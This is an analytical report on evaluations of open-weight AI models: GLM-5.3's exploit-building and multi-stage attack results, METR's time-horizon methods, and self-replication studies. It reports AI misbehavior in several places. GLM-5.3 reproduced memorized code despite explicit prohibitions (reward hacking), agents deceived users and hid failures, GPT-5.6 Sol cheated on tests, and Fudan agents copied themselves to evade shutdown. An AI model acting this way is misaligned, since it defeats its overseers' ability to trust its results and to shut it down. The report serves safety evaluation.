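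Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, during 2027. He assumes they lag 4 to 6 months behind closed models, which would put the first of them between January and March. But UK AISI based the lag it published in July on open-weight models that matched closed ones released in February or earlier. It warned at the time that it was not predicting whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not clearly done so by July. GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that they can, because it nearly tied with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in Anthropic's tests a month later.

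## GLM-5.3: what outside testers found about its cyber abilities

At least four outside organizations tested GLM-5.3 in the months after its release. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, 2026, and Anthropic followed on September 29. Japan's AI Safety Institute and the security-testing firm Irregular reported at the end of October. GLM-5.3 did best at building exploits for single flaws, where it came close to Claude Mythos Preview. It was still well behind the leading closed models on long, multi-stage attacks.

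### Exploits for known flaws

CAISI, Anthropic, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all used ExploitBench. A model can earn up to 16 points on each of the test's 41 flaws. The table shows average scores per flaw from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the institute's findings.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
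| Japan's institute, first settings | 0.61 | 2.80 | 5.22 |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 8.34 | 3.37 | Not rerun |
| Z.ai | about 8.70 | – | – |
| CAISI, best of three attempts | about 9.8 | – | – |

The Japanese institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, had reported on October 2 that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on tests of GLM-5.2, so it then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, with one attempt at each flaw and a limit of 300 turns.

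At first GLM-5.3 seemed much worse than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that it had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 flaws, and an exploit earns points only if that tool runs it. The testers changed three settings in the scaffold. They sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept the reasoning they received in its context, and explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the average score rose almost fourteenfold. The same changes raised GLM-5.2's score by only a fifth. The institute could not tell how much each change had contributed.

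The institute's first run alone would have been evidence that open-weight models were getting worse at building exploits. Brand and Lambert had complained that CAISI's plain scaffold leads it to underestimate Chinese models, and the first result is an extreme case of that problem.

With the revised settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top of the five levels on eight flaws. It ran code of its own choosing on seven of them, and on the eighth it controlled which instruction the program would execute next. GLM-5.2 reached the top level on none and Opus 4.8 on one. GLM-5.3 reached at least the third level on 31 flaws, compared with 5 for GLM-5.2 and 19 for Opus 4.8.

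The improvement over GLM-5.2 is unlikely to be luck. GLM-5.3 did better on all eight flaws where the two models' top-level results differed. If the models were equally good, the chance of all eight favoring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^8, or less than 1%.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reliable because the institute did not rerun that model with the new settings. Opus 4.8's score of 5.22 is 33% of the maximum, while CAISI had measured 38% in July. GLM-5.3's 52% is well above both figures.

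CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 may come from its scoring method rather than from better performance by the model. CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and kept the best result. If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.88^3, or 32%.

The best of several attempts is a reasonable measure of what an attacker could do when developing a browser exploit. The attacker can test it on their own copy of the browser, where a failed attempt takes time and money but alerts nobody. An attacker who fails inside a company's network, however, may not get another chance.

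The 9.8 points CAISI gave GLM-5.3 are about 61% of the maximum. In July, Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, scored 32% in CAISI's testing, so the best open-weight score nearly doubled between two models released a month apart. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. CAISI may have handled repeated attempts differently in the two reports, so GLM-5.3's slightly higher score is not good evidence that it is better than Mythos Preview. It does suggest the two are close, which fits CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag on its combined cyber benchmarks.

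The attempts were cheap. 日本時事新聞 reports the institute's estimate that one attempt at all 41 flaws cost $679 and took about 74 hours of running time. That is about $97 for each of the seven flaws on which GLM-5.3 ran its own code. GLM-5.3 used more tokens on average than either of the other models to first reach the lowest level of the test, but its lower prices kept the cost to $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. Some attackers may avoid even that cost by running an open-weight model on cloud systems they have taken over, as in a reported case the institute mentions.

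The institute warns against reading these scores as successful attacks on a browser, because it ran the JavaScript engine by itself. In a real browser, a model that takes control of the engine still has to get past other protections that isolate the engine from the rest of the computer.

### Fifty successes against fifty-six

Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3's 50 in 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview's 56 (13.7%) differ by 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be:

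1.96 × √(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview.

This range includes zero, so the result gives no good reason to think that Mythos Preview is better, but it does not prove that the models are equal. GLM-5.3 succeeds only about 12% of the time, so a 6-point lead would mean that Mythos Preview produces about 50% more exploits from the same number of attempts.

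The attempts were probably not independent either. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were most likely ten per flaw. Some flaws are much easier than others, and a model that has exploited one nine times will probably do it a tenth time, which adds little information about how the model would do on a flaw outside the test.

At the extreme, a model would either always succeed or always fail on a given flaw. GLM-5.3's 50 successes would then come from just five flaws, and Mythos Preview's 56 from five or six. Anthropic would in effect have 41 observations of each model instead of 410, and the margin of error would be √10 times as large, about 14.5 points.

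The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians correct for repeated attempts by multiplying the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts at each flaw and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). An earlier result gives a rough idea of ρ. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. If its 56 successes for Anthropic were spread evenly over 18 flaws, it succeeded about three times in ten on each of those and never on the rest, which makes ρ about 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, and the margin of error rises from 4.6 points to 7.7.

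Testing both models on the same flaws helps because a flaw that is hard for both lowers both scores and barely changes the difference. The margin would shrink again to about 4 points if the models mostly succeeded on the same flaws, but would stay near 8 if they succeeded on different ones. "Roughly level" is therefore a fair description of the result, but the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either model.

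Anthropic also has an internal benchmark for exploiting compiled programs. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The two-task gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is very weak evidence of which is better.

The gap between four successes and none is more informative. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks less than 2% of the time (0.96^100). On Anthropic's benchmark, as on ExploitBench, the evidence that GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has caught up with Mythos Preview.

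### New flaws and remembered code

Neither benchmark shows whether GLM-5.3 can find flaws that nobody has reported. The Japanese institute notes that the model may have seen analyses, fixes or working exploits for ExploitBench's flaws during training, and that the scores cannot show whether it remembered a solution or worked one out.

Anthropic's sessions with human researchers are better evidence on this point, because a model cannot have memorized an unpublished flaw. The researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in several kinds of widely used software, and in one session the model combined some of them into a working exploit. Epoch AI's demonstration against Firefox is further evidence, from outside Anthropic, that people can build serious exploits with the model.

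The researchers also used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, to produce an exploit from flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

But Anthropic's researchers are experts, so their sessions show only that GLM-5.3 is useful to people who already know how to look for flaws. OpenAI's description of High requires more than this, because it involves automating both discovery and exploitation. Needing only 20 minutes of a researcher's attention is close to automation, but the researchers spent that time exploiting known flaws, and they may have made decisions that a less skilled person would have got wrong.

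Z.ai claims in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, to have the best results yet on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. It also says the model improved most over GLM-5.2 in the later stages of exploitation. This agrees with the Japanese results, in which GLM-5.3's lead was most obvious at the higher levels. The CyberGym claim calls for more caution because of what Irregular found when it tested the model on a similar skill.

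Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed the records of successful runs with the help of an AI agent. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the runs examined, according to Help Net Security. Sometimes the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The share of runs that would have failed without the remembered code must therefore be lower than 80%.

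On a test like this one, a model that remembers the original code can look for the planted flaw by comparing that code with the altered version. This does not work for a flaw that has been in the software all along, because the remembered code contains it too. A high score for finding planted flaws may therefore be a poor measure of the ability to find real ones. Cutting off the internet does not stop a model from using remembered code, which is stored in its weights.

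Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing, so memory probably distorts the absolute scores more than it distorts the comparison between open-weight and closed models.

Memory is also a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's improvement on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 has the same base model but fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, so the improvement came from post-training. That training may have included public exploits for some of the flaws, but it may equally have taught the model to work more persistently or write better code.

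For some attacks, it hardly matters whether the model memorized an exploit or worked it out itself. A criminal attacking a company that has not installed its updates needs only a working exploit for a known flaw. Memorization mainly weakens claims that the model can find new flaws.

In a separate set of tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected answer by breaking a rule central to the test. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

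GLM-5.3's disobedience is mostly a problem for organizations that want to use the model in their own systems, since it does not make the model better at hacking and criminals would place fewer restrictions on it. Irregular advises these organizations to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it more access. The behavior fits a wider pattern. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. There was no evidence that any of those agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as some agents at American companies had.

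### Attacks in several stages

Irregular's main test was closer to a real intrusion. Its 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and take place in simulated networks. The agent has to choose a route to its objective, complete steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai released them. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, so refusals did not lower its score.

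The model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. In those three, it started from a limited position, worked across several machines and obtained the target data, writing its own tools and repairing them when they broke.

Closed models did much better. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. GLM-5.3's three out of 13 implies a true completion rate of between 5% and 54%, while nine out of ten implies between 55% and nearly 100%. These ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the tests were not identical, and GPT-6 Astra may have had an easier or harder set of scenarios.

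The "at least once" standard is also generous, because a model that completes a scenario on only one attempt gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time. The result is therefore weak evidence of reliability, as is Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones.

Irregular says GLM-5.3's results follow a progression it had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out eight months later. If it is near the start of that progression, it is further behind on long attacks than CAISI's four-month estimate suggests. Eight months is only a rough guess, because Irregular has not said that GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.2 are equal. But UK AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which kept up with Opus 4.6 on short exercises and fell behind it on The Last Ones.

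Irregular's test is relevant to the other half of OpenAI's description of High, automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". GLM-5.3 automated a few complete operations in simulation. Whether the targets were hardened enough depends on what defenses the scenarios included and how closely those defenses resembled a real company's. GLM-5.3's place in the progression that began with GPT-5.2 does not by itself show High ability, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two months before it first treated a model as High in cyber.

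### Where the testers agree, and what they stand to gain

No tester disputes that GLM-5.3 was a large advance on earlier open-weight models. The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 scored about two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and Z.ai says the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation benchmarks.

The testers compared GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview is the most useful for judging whether GLM-5.3 can do what that model could. CAISI's comparison with the American frontier and Irregular's with GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, show how far closed models had advanced.

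Like Anthropic, Z.ai gains if people believe that GLM-5.3 is powerful, because it wants customers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools for cyber defense. That argument would be much weaker if GLM-5.3 were not a serious alternative to Mythos. The two companies' agreement about the model's ability is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between rivals usually is.

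CAISI's interests are less clear. Officials who want to show that American AI dominates would prefer a large gap between American and Chinese models, while those who want companies to avoid Chinese models might want GLM-5.3 to look dangerous. CAISI's findings partly suited both groups, because GLM-5.3 was the strongest model of its kind but still behind American models.

Irregular earns its money from testing, so it benefits when organizations follow its advice to test models before trusting them. That gives it a reason to emphasize the broken instructions, but no obvious reason to misreport how many scenarios GLM-5.3 completed.

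The Japanese institute is the most convincing of the five on exploit-building. It has no model to sell, it explained why its first run failed, and its new result overturned a conclusion it had published four weeks earlier. It did promote AI-MEVIS, a method that uses results like these to help companies decide which flaws to fix first, but it acknowledged that it had not tested whether the method works.

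Anyone who reruns ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 should check how often the model calls the grading tool before trusting a low score.

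## METR's tests of autonomy and AI research

A model that writes browser exploits may still be poor at running a research project, so the cyber results are weak evidence about autonomy or AI research. METR has tested open-weight models on both since early 2025. It found that year's models to be well below any level it considered dangerous. But its public log of time horizons, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025.

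### From human hours to a time horizon

METR described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

METR records each of an agent's runs as a success or a failure, and counts a success achieved only by cheating as a failure. It then fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

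p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b), which is always shorter.

Kimi K2 Thinking has a 50% horizon of about 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, which gives its curve a slope (b) of roughly 0.88. The curve predicts that the model would succeed about 13% of the time on a task that takes a person eight hours.

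CAISI's combined score uses a similar curve, but CAISI estimates a task's difficulty from which models solve it. METR's unit, human working time, is easier to interpret but also easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent can work, since agents usually finish much faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

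The people METR pays to do its tasks are new to each one, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. The tasks are also tidier than most real work because a program has to be able to score them.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Each is an optimization problem in machine learning. One task is to restore the performance of a small language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, have been shuffled. The agent has to run experiments, write code and make good use of limited computing power.

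A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches a reference solution. For comparison, 61 experts with professional machine learning experience averaged 0.64 across 71 eight-hour attempts, in which they could use AI assistants. METR rated DeepSeek's models on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the seventh because a model can do well on it by guessing numbers and getting lucky.

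METR gave the DeepSeek models longer time budgets by running them repeatedly and counting only the best run. An eight-hour budget meant 16 separate half-hour runs. If a single run has a 5% chance of producing a good solution, 16 runs have a 56% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95^16). Similarly, METR used the better of two experts' eight-hour attempts to represent 16 hours of human work.

Taking the best of many runs is fair when the researcher can easily score each result, as on RE-Bench. It would help less in research where it takes months to learn which of 16 ideas was right. RE-Bench also gives the agent a problem to work on, whereas a full replacement for a research team would have to choose its own.

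### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

METR published its first report on an open-weight model, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, on February 12, 2025. On a set of 83 tasks, V3 had a 50% time horizon of about 30 minutes, roughly the same as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released six months before V3. Given eight hours for each RE-Bench task, V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile given the same time.

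METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, published on March 5, reports that R1 did only slightly better than V3, with a horizon of 35 minutes on 76 tasks, compared with 33 for V3. METR had expected a much larger improvement because R1 reasons at length before each answer. R1 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and well behind the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

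R1 matched a 28th-percentile expert on RE-Bench when given 16 hours per task. OpenAI's o1 did about as well in one hour. METR calls GPT-4o comparable to R1 in its summary but better than R1 in its detailed results. This discrepancy doesn't change METR's conclusion that R1 was probably not good enough at research to speed up algorithmic progress significantly.

METR estimated that open-weight models were then about seven months behind, but cost 5 to 28 times less to run, depending on the host. The lag looks shorter if R1's closest match is o1-preview, which was four months old when DeepSeek released R1.

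METR designed all of the autonomy tasks to be easier than real cybercrime, self-replication or automated AI research. A model that failed many of them probably lacked dangerous autonomy, but one that matched people on every task might still be harmless. The 2025 results are therefore stronger evidence that V3 and R1 lacked dangerous autonomy than high scores would have been that they had it.

METR's results are weaker evidence about how capable other people could make the same models. V3 often repeated a failed action many times and behaved more like a chatbot than an agent. R1 sometimes invented the output of a tool it had not used, and it recovered poorly from mistakes. METR suspected that basic extra training in agent work could improve V3 significantly, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power could have tried that. The original time-horizon paper attributes much of the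 progress in closed models to better reliability and recovery from mistakes, two areas where DeepSeek's models were weak.

METR also checked whether V3's reputation came from memorized test questions. It tested the model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, then on paraphrased versions and on 18 questions that had never been public. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and about 10% better on the unpublished questions. Memorization therefore does not explain why V3 answers science questions well but performs poorly as an agent.

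### Later results on one scale

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists a June 27, 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, in which neither company was involved. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) identifies models from Alibaba, Qwen's maker, only by the company's name, but two of them have published horizons. Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, had a horizon of 2 minutes, and Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, had one of 5 minutes.

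These figures come from Time Horizon 1.0, a suite of 170 tasks that METR used for most models in 2025. The table compares each of the main open-weight models tested on it with the closed model that had the most similar 50% horizon and with the best closed model released by the end of the same month.

| Open-weight model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Similar closed model | Best closed model by month's end |
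|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (19 min) | o1 (41 min) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (30 min) | o3 (1 h 34 min) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 7 min | o1, December 2024 (41 min) | GPT-5 (2 h 18 min) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (56 min) | Claude Opus 4.5 (4 h 49 min) |

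V3's horizon fell from 30 minutes in the February report to 18 minutes on this suite, which tested the same model on different tasks. METR had reported a horizon of 35 minutes for R1 in March, and R1-0528's was 32 minutes. Because the tasks had changed, that difference does not show that DeepSeek's revision made R1 worse.

Compared with the most similar closed model, V3 was about six months behind, R1-0528 about seven, and gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking eight or slightly more. This is consistent with the lag of 6 to 10 months that UK AISI found in cyber tests during 2025. The apparent growth in the lag may be noise, because each horizon is very uncertain. For example, METR (2026) gives a range of 28 to 94 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's score.

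Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to GPT-5 in CAISI's software and mathematics tests, but its time horizon was less than half as long as GPT-5's. METR accessed the model through a hosting company, Novita AI, which may have affected the result. But GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern in UK AISI's tests, where it did better on short exercises than on a long attack.

### The closed frontier since then

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, none of them open-weight, partly because it left out models that had been far from the frontier. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes on the new suite, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

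Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes therefore can't be compared directly with scores on the new scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its closest match, rose only from 56 to 60 minutes with the change, so Kimi K2 Thinking would probably still have scored about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring, with an 80% horizon of about three hours.

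METR's suite was not built to measure horizons that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The newer suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a similar problem with shorter tasks, noting that only 14 of METR's samples fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 scored. Their topics are public, so a developer could train for them, even unintentionally. This matters less for the early DeepSeek results, which fell below that range, than for the results of any model released since.

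Cheating has made the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable. GLM-5.3 broke explicit rules in Irregular's tests, so cheating might well make its horizon hard to measure too.

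### How long a horizon would be worrying

METR is mainly concerned with two ways autonomous agents could lead to a loss of human control. Agents might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise cause a very rapid jump in AI capabilities. They might also become able to acquire computing resources, keep them and avoid being shut down, which METR calls rogue replication.

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that the horizons of OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours for the next six months, and judged that this was still too short for either danger. METR was fairly confident that a model with a horizon under 20 hours would not be dangerous, but it did not treat 20 hours as a threshold above which a model would be.

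Part of METR's reasoning concerns the time people spend checking an agent's work. If a programmer hands all coding to an agent, but reviewing and correcting the result takes a fraction c of the time the coding would have taken, the programmer can be at most 1/c times as fast, even if the agent works instantly. METR thinks that in some areas careful review takes more than 10% of the time needed to write the code, which keeps the speed-up below tenfold. A larger speed-up would require agents reliable enough that people could stop checking most of their work.

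METR also expects agents to do worse in real settings than on its tasks. In early 2025, when leading models had horizons of about an hour, it ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also ran an agent on a few similar tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review.

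The trial covered one kind of programmer and the tools of that time, so it does not show what agents can do now. But it is useful for judging Kimi K2 Thinking, whose time horizon was about the same as those of the leading models in early 2025. A model with a one-hour horizon does not necessarily speed up skilled programmers at all, let alone tenfold.

METR's level also differs from the developers' thresholds for AI research. Anthropic, for example, asks whether models have doubled the pace of AI progress or could replace its research staff. A tenfold gain in researchers' speed might be more than enough to double the pace of progress, so an agent could meet Anthropic's threshold before METR's. Neither 20 hours nor a high RE-Bench score would show that an agent had met Anthropic's threshold.

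The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and 20 hours can be expressed in doublings, because horizons have grown roughly exponentially:

log₂(20 × 60 / 58) ≈ 4.4

At one doubling every four months, 4.4 doublings take about 17 months, so open-weight models would reach 20 hours around April 2027. Reaching 40 hours would take only one more doubling, until about August 2027.

The estimated date depends more on the assumed pace than on the exact level. On the newer suite, METR found that closed models' horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, open-weight models would reach 20 hours in late November 2026. But on the older suite, open-weight models' horizons rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over ten months, doubling about every six months. At that rate, they would reach 20 hours in early 2028.

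### The missing results for 2026

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates a faster pace. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted its own trend to METR's data and found that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that their horizons double every 3.9 months. At that rate, starting from Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, open-weight models would reach a horizon of about five and a half hours by September 2026.

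Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The data is a bigger problem, because the rapid growth seems to depend on how weak the early Qwen models were. From Qwen2-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking, horizons doubled about every three and a half months, but most of that growth came before 2025. METR's log has no open-weight model from 2026, so the recent part of Mozilla's trend is probably extrapolation.

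METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its latest reports on individual models, which evaluated two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's log and those two evaluations give no time horizon or RE-Bench score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

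This limits any claim about what these models can do. No such result shows that GLM-5.3 could automate AI research. The evidence that it is far from doing so comes mostly from tests of models that are at least a year old, from a period when time horizons were growing several-fold each year.

Software benchmarks offer some indirect evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 and trailed Opus 4.8 by roughly four points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line. But it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's PortBench. CAISI's overall score put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, whose horizon METR had estimated at about six and a half hours. If GLM-5.2's horizon were similar, it would be far longer than Kimi K2 Thinking's but well short of 20 hours.

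That estimate may be too high, because Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon was much shorter than its scores on some other tests suggested. GLM-5.3's horizon is harder to estimate. It came close to Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, at building exploits, but that is a narrow skill. GLM-5.3 also failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which is a reason to doubt that its horizon is as long.

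The size of the newest models is an obstacle to rogue replication that time horizons don't measure. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running the model requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. An agent trying to survive without human help would have to pay for that hardware or steal it, and keep its owners from noticing. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware, but they are less capable.

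## Academic tests against red lines, including self-replication

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had crossed the red line of self-replication. A red line is a level of ability that nobody should let an AI system reach. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in nine of ten attempts, and one running on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five of ten. On METR's tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had a time horizon of only five minutes. It is hard to see how a model that weak could be close to escaping human control, so the significance of the result depends heavily on what the Fudan group counted as replication.

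### What the Fudan group counted

To pass the test, a running AI system had to create another with the same functions, and the copy had to keep running independently of the original. Both the model and the agent software that passes tasks to it had to be working at the end, with no human help after the first instruction. The group chose open-weight models because a copy of an agent built on OpenAI's o1 would stop working if OpenAI switched off its servers.

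The agent received a one-sentence instruction to replicate itself on the machine it was already using. It started in a folder containing its own code and the model's weights, and it could run commands. Before each action, the scaffold made the model write down how it understood the situation, what was missing, what it had learned and its next three moves. Pan and colleagues describe the scaffold as a slight improvement on those OpenAI and Google had used.

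Neither model ever refused. In three runs, Llama 3.1 could not work out how to replicate. For example, it did not account for a working copy needing its own model. In another failed run, an agent shut down its own model over a suspected conflict between programs.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models and a separate target. The agent had to log in to a service that allocated a container (an isolated environment that works like a separate computer), move its files there, install missing software and start both programs. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Qwen2.5-32B and a large Mistral model each succeeded in seven, and Qwen2.5-14B in three.

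A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9^10), so more than 11 models may have some ability to copy themselves.

Size is a major obstacle to self-replication for the newest models, but Qwen2.5-14B succeeded and is small enough to run on a good personal computer. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 30 gigabytes, roughly a fiftieth of Kimi K3's size. Success also rose with general ability (a correlation of about 0.69). Today's much stronger open-weight models would probably pass the same test if they had the hardware.

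### Copying and surviving

The main objection to the red-line claim is that an agent would have to do much more to survive in the world than copy itself inside a prepared machine. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers gave the agent its login details and a container with a data-center processor already attached. Nobody tried to find or remove the copy, and a run counted as a success once the copy answered a greeting. Rogue replication, as METR uses the term, would also require the agent to obtain its own computing power and keep its copies running while people tried to shut them down.

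The 2024 experiment on avoiding shutdown has a similar weakness. The agent copied itself before the shutdown took effect, but only because the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the agent to replicate first. This shows that a malicious person could build such a system, but not that the model would try to avoid shutdown on its own. In the 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent working on another task detected that it was about to be shut down and copied itself without being told to. Those cases are more worrying, but they still took place in an environment where copying was easy.

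The Fudan test was harder in one respect than those OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used. Fudan's agents had to copy themselves completely, so that the copy could make more copies, whereas the companies' agents had to install a small stand-in model, Mistral-7B. But the companies' tests were closer to real-world conditions, since DeepMind's used Google's cloud service and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet.

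Both companies had reported that their models could do only a few parts of the job. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies failed to elicit their models' full abilities. That is possible, and the Fudan group published its full scaffold so others could check. But the group did not run o1 or Gemini on its own task, so the difference could equally be because its task was easier.

Self-replication's status as a red line is also doubtful. Pan and colleagues point out that international statements on AI safety list it among the few red lines, and that leading companies ranked it at their highest level of risk. But Anthropic had dropped replication as a full threshold two months before the first paper, and by April 2025 OpenAI had no risk level for it.

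### Replication split into skills

UK AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides autonomous replication into the abilities an agent would need: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, copying itself onto new computers, and staying on them. It tests each ability separately, using simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

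This makes failure more informative than success. A model that fails any part probably can't replicate on its own, which a developer can use as evidence that the model is safe. But UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes every part could put them together. As on The Last Ones, the chances of failure compound across stages. An agent that completed each of four independent stages 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time.

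UK AISI reports that success on its self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. This is the best evidence in this area that the danger is growing, but the tasks are simplified, and the result concerns the most capable models available rather than open-weight models in particular. UK AISI also reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

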